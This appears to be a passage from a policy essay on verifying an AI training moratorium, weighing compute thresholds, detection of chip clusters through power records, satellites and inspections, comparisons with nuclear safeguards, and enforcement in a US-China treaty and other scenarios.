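The MIRI draft shows how demanding a strict moratorium would be. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the use of more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

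The main limit is 10^24 FLOP, which some existing models exceed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will keep increasing what developers can do with the same amount of compute.

The table gives their estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limit, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, and of how useful three checks would be to a foreign verifier.

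| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful |
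| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful |

Large data centres are easy to find, but their operators could break the rule in an afternoon, so periodic inspections would be useless there. The draft requires continuous on-site monitoring, with inspectors present at first. If the inspectors couldn't determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

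Small clusters train slowly, which leaves plenty of time to detect them, but they are hard to find. Parshall's results suggest that Scher and colleagues were too pessimistic about using power records to find them, at least where the utility cooperates. The draft's registration deadlines look optimistic. One article gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest. Two years seems more realistic, but one of these small clusters could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time.

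#### How a lower limit multiplies the sites

Parshall calculates that a secret run of 10^27 FLOP within two years would need about 20,000 H100s, even on assumptions generous to the violator. At a single site, these chips would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide that. A 16-chip cluster draws only about 25 kilowatts, and a building would need an average load of at least 128 kilowatts to hide it. Most of the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts fall short of that threshold, but far more than fifty could still be hosts.

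Splitting a run among many small sites gives a violator limited protection, because inspectors need to find only one of them. Suppose power records narrow the search to 100,000 possible sites. If a violator divided the 20,000 chips into 1,250 clusters of 16, each at its own site, inspectors would need only about 240 random visits for a 95% chance of finding one. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would be harder to detect because it needs far fewer sites. Ten clusters of 16 could finish it in about 73 days if linking them wasted little time, and inspectors would need about 26,000 visits in that time for the same chance.

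Better training methods would make the search progressively harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep pace, the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below one H100 within three years, which would bring powerful home computers under surveillance. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Chip checks do not detect research done with little computation, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, employment records and auditors placed in high-risk organisations.

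Negotiators could instead choose a limit they can verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly begin at 10^26 FLOP and lower the limit as detection improved. But the initial limit would allow training runs that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

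The IAEA has long experience with this kind of verification. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras, more than 23,000 seals, nuclear material accounts, inspections and satellite images. A chip registry would serve the same purpose as the material accounts. The AI chip supply chain may even be easier to control than the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use product covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

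Chips are harder to control than uranium in other ways. Ansari points out that they are not radioactive, so border sensors won't detect them. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can remove it, but seizing chips after a forbidden training run would leave any copies of the model in place.

Nuclear safeguards also took decades to develop, and they did not stop every country. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Preventing most violations was still valuable, because each additional nuclear state adds to the danger. Scher and colleagues want a stricter standard for AI because they believe a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic. The nuclear precedent is much better evidence that inspections are feasible than that they could meet this standard.

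### Four cases

#### One country and its own companies

If the United States limited its own companies to training runs of 10^26 FLOP, it could check compliance largely with existing methods. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates these records, customer identity checks and workload classification as strong fits for domestic regulation. Officials could also demand documents, question employees under oath and visit without notice. The chips' owners are few and well known, and most have too much to lose to risk a secret training run.

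Regulators lack a law and a way to combine the records of different companies. Ansari describes a calculation in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could be disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. A regulator could catch this if cloud companies had to share their customers' computing totals, though front companies would make it harder.

The main gap in an American moratorium would be training done abroad. An American developer could rent chips overseas, and the moratorium would not bind foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Secret government projects would be another gap.

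#### An alliance that controls the chip supply

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Countries would accept inspections in return for access to chips. The United States and its allies could start with export licences, chip counts at packaging factories and site visits as a condition of sale, all of which exist in some form. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add limits on the number of chips produced.

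The alliance has no shared registry and cannot disable chips it has already delivered. Usage licences could eventually let it disable new chips after delivery. Until then, a customer that expelled the inspectors would lose future deliveries but keep the chips it already had.

Smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips are the obvious ways to evade on-chip controls, and pressure on China could increase the supply of Chinese-made ones. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict export controls can speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry. An alliance also has trouble restraining its leading members. The Netherlands could in principle withhold chipmaking machines from an American-led programme that broke the rules, but it is hard to imagine the Dutch doing so.

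#### A treaty between the United States and China

The suspected violator of a moratorium may be a government with its own intelligence service, chip designers and secret sites. But inspectors at known data centres could already count chips, seal servers, attach power probes and, where they remained unsure, insist that the operator switch the machines off. Satellites would also help verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP. By Parshall's figures, a hidden run on 29,000 H100s would draw about 47 megawatts, so a violator would have to spread it over at least five sites to keep each below 10 megawatts.

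The missing parts are mainly those that would let the data centres keep working normally: a trusted cluster for re-running declared work, network devices that both sides accept, and chips whose records stay intact even if the owner tries to tamper with them. Such chips may not be widespread until the 2030s. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each side a reason to make the enclosures hard to open.

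A violator's best route would be to fill five or six medium-sized sites in ordinary industrial buildings with unregistered chips. Power records would be less useful than in Parshall's study, because the suspected government could control the utility. Detection would therefore depend on intelligence, informants and challenge inspections.

The MIRI draft treaty gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site, which is fast enough, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has agreed unanimously. This is a serious weakness because the council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft is partly modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule can't work in a two-member council, but the treaty could give each side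 a fixed number of inspections that the other may not refuse.

With that change, and a limit near 10^26 FLOP, a treaty could probably make a hidden training run risky, though it could not make one impossible. Confidence would be much lower with a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

#### A state outside any treaty

A state that has not signed a moratorium agreement has no obligation to allow inspections. Other countries could still refuse to sell it chips, watch it by satellite, recruit informants and monitor any chips it rented abroad. These measures would probably be enough to reveal a large new data centre, particularly in a country with few chips and little spare electricity.

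They would have no way to confirm a suspicion without spying, or to learn what a known data centre was doing. A state with several thousand smuggled chips could run them in an unremarkable building for a year or more. The threat would also grow with time. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Their draft therefore denies chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join.

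### The case for hardware and the case against

Supporters have a good answer to doubts about detectors and tampering, which is that it is much easier to verify that a computer is switched off than to verify what it is computing. *How to Catch a GPU* applies this to known and future chips. If inspectors can't check a data centre, its operator can cut power to the whole building, and if they can't track a factory's output, the factory can stop production. Imperfect technology would then lead to lost business rather than a forbidden model, and more chips could run as the technology improved.

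Al Ramiah and colleagues don't expect hardware to enforce a moratorium alone. They argue that enforcement needs tracking, law and limits on chips, and fails if any one is missing. On this view, the critics of 2023 were wrong to treat training as undetectable, because a violator has to hide the chips, the power use and the staff at the same time for months.

The first argument against verifiability is that inspectors can't switch off chips if they don't know where they are. Smuggled chips alone are probably enough for many forbidden training runs. If the threefold annual gain in efficiency continued, a model that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. A moratorium might therefore be verifiable at first but gradually become unverifiable, unless it also slowed research.

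Critics can also ask who would act on a violation, even if every check works. Inspectors and intelligence agencies detected North Korea's nuclear programme, and the United Nations imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. The MIRI draft would authorise responses ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Such threats might deter a small state, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because a strike on either could start a nuclear war.

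The more realistic penalty for a major power that breaks the moratorium is that its rival resumes training. That could deter a government that wants the pause to last, but not one that expects to win the race. If the rival chose to ignore the evidence, perhaps to protect a trade deal, the forbidden run would continue even though it had been detected.
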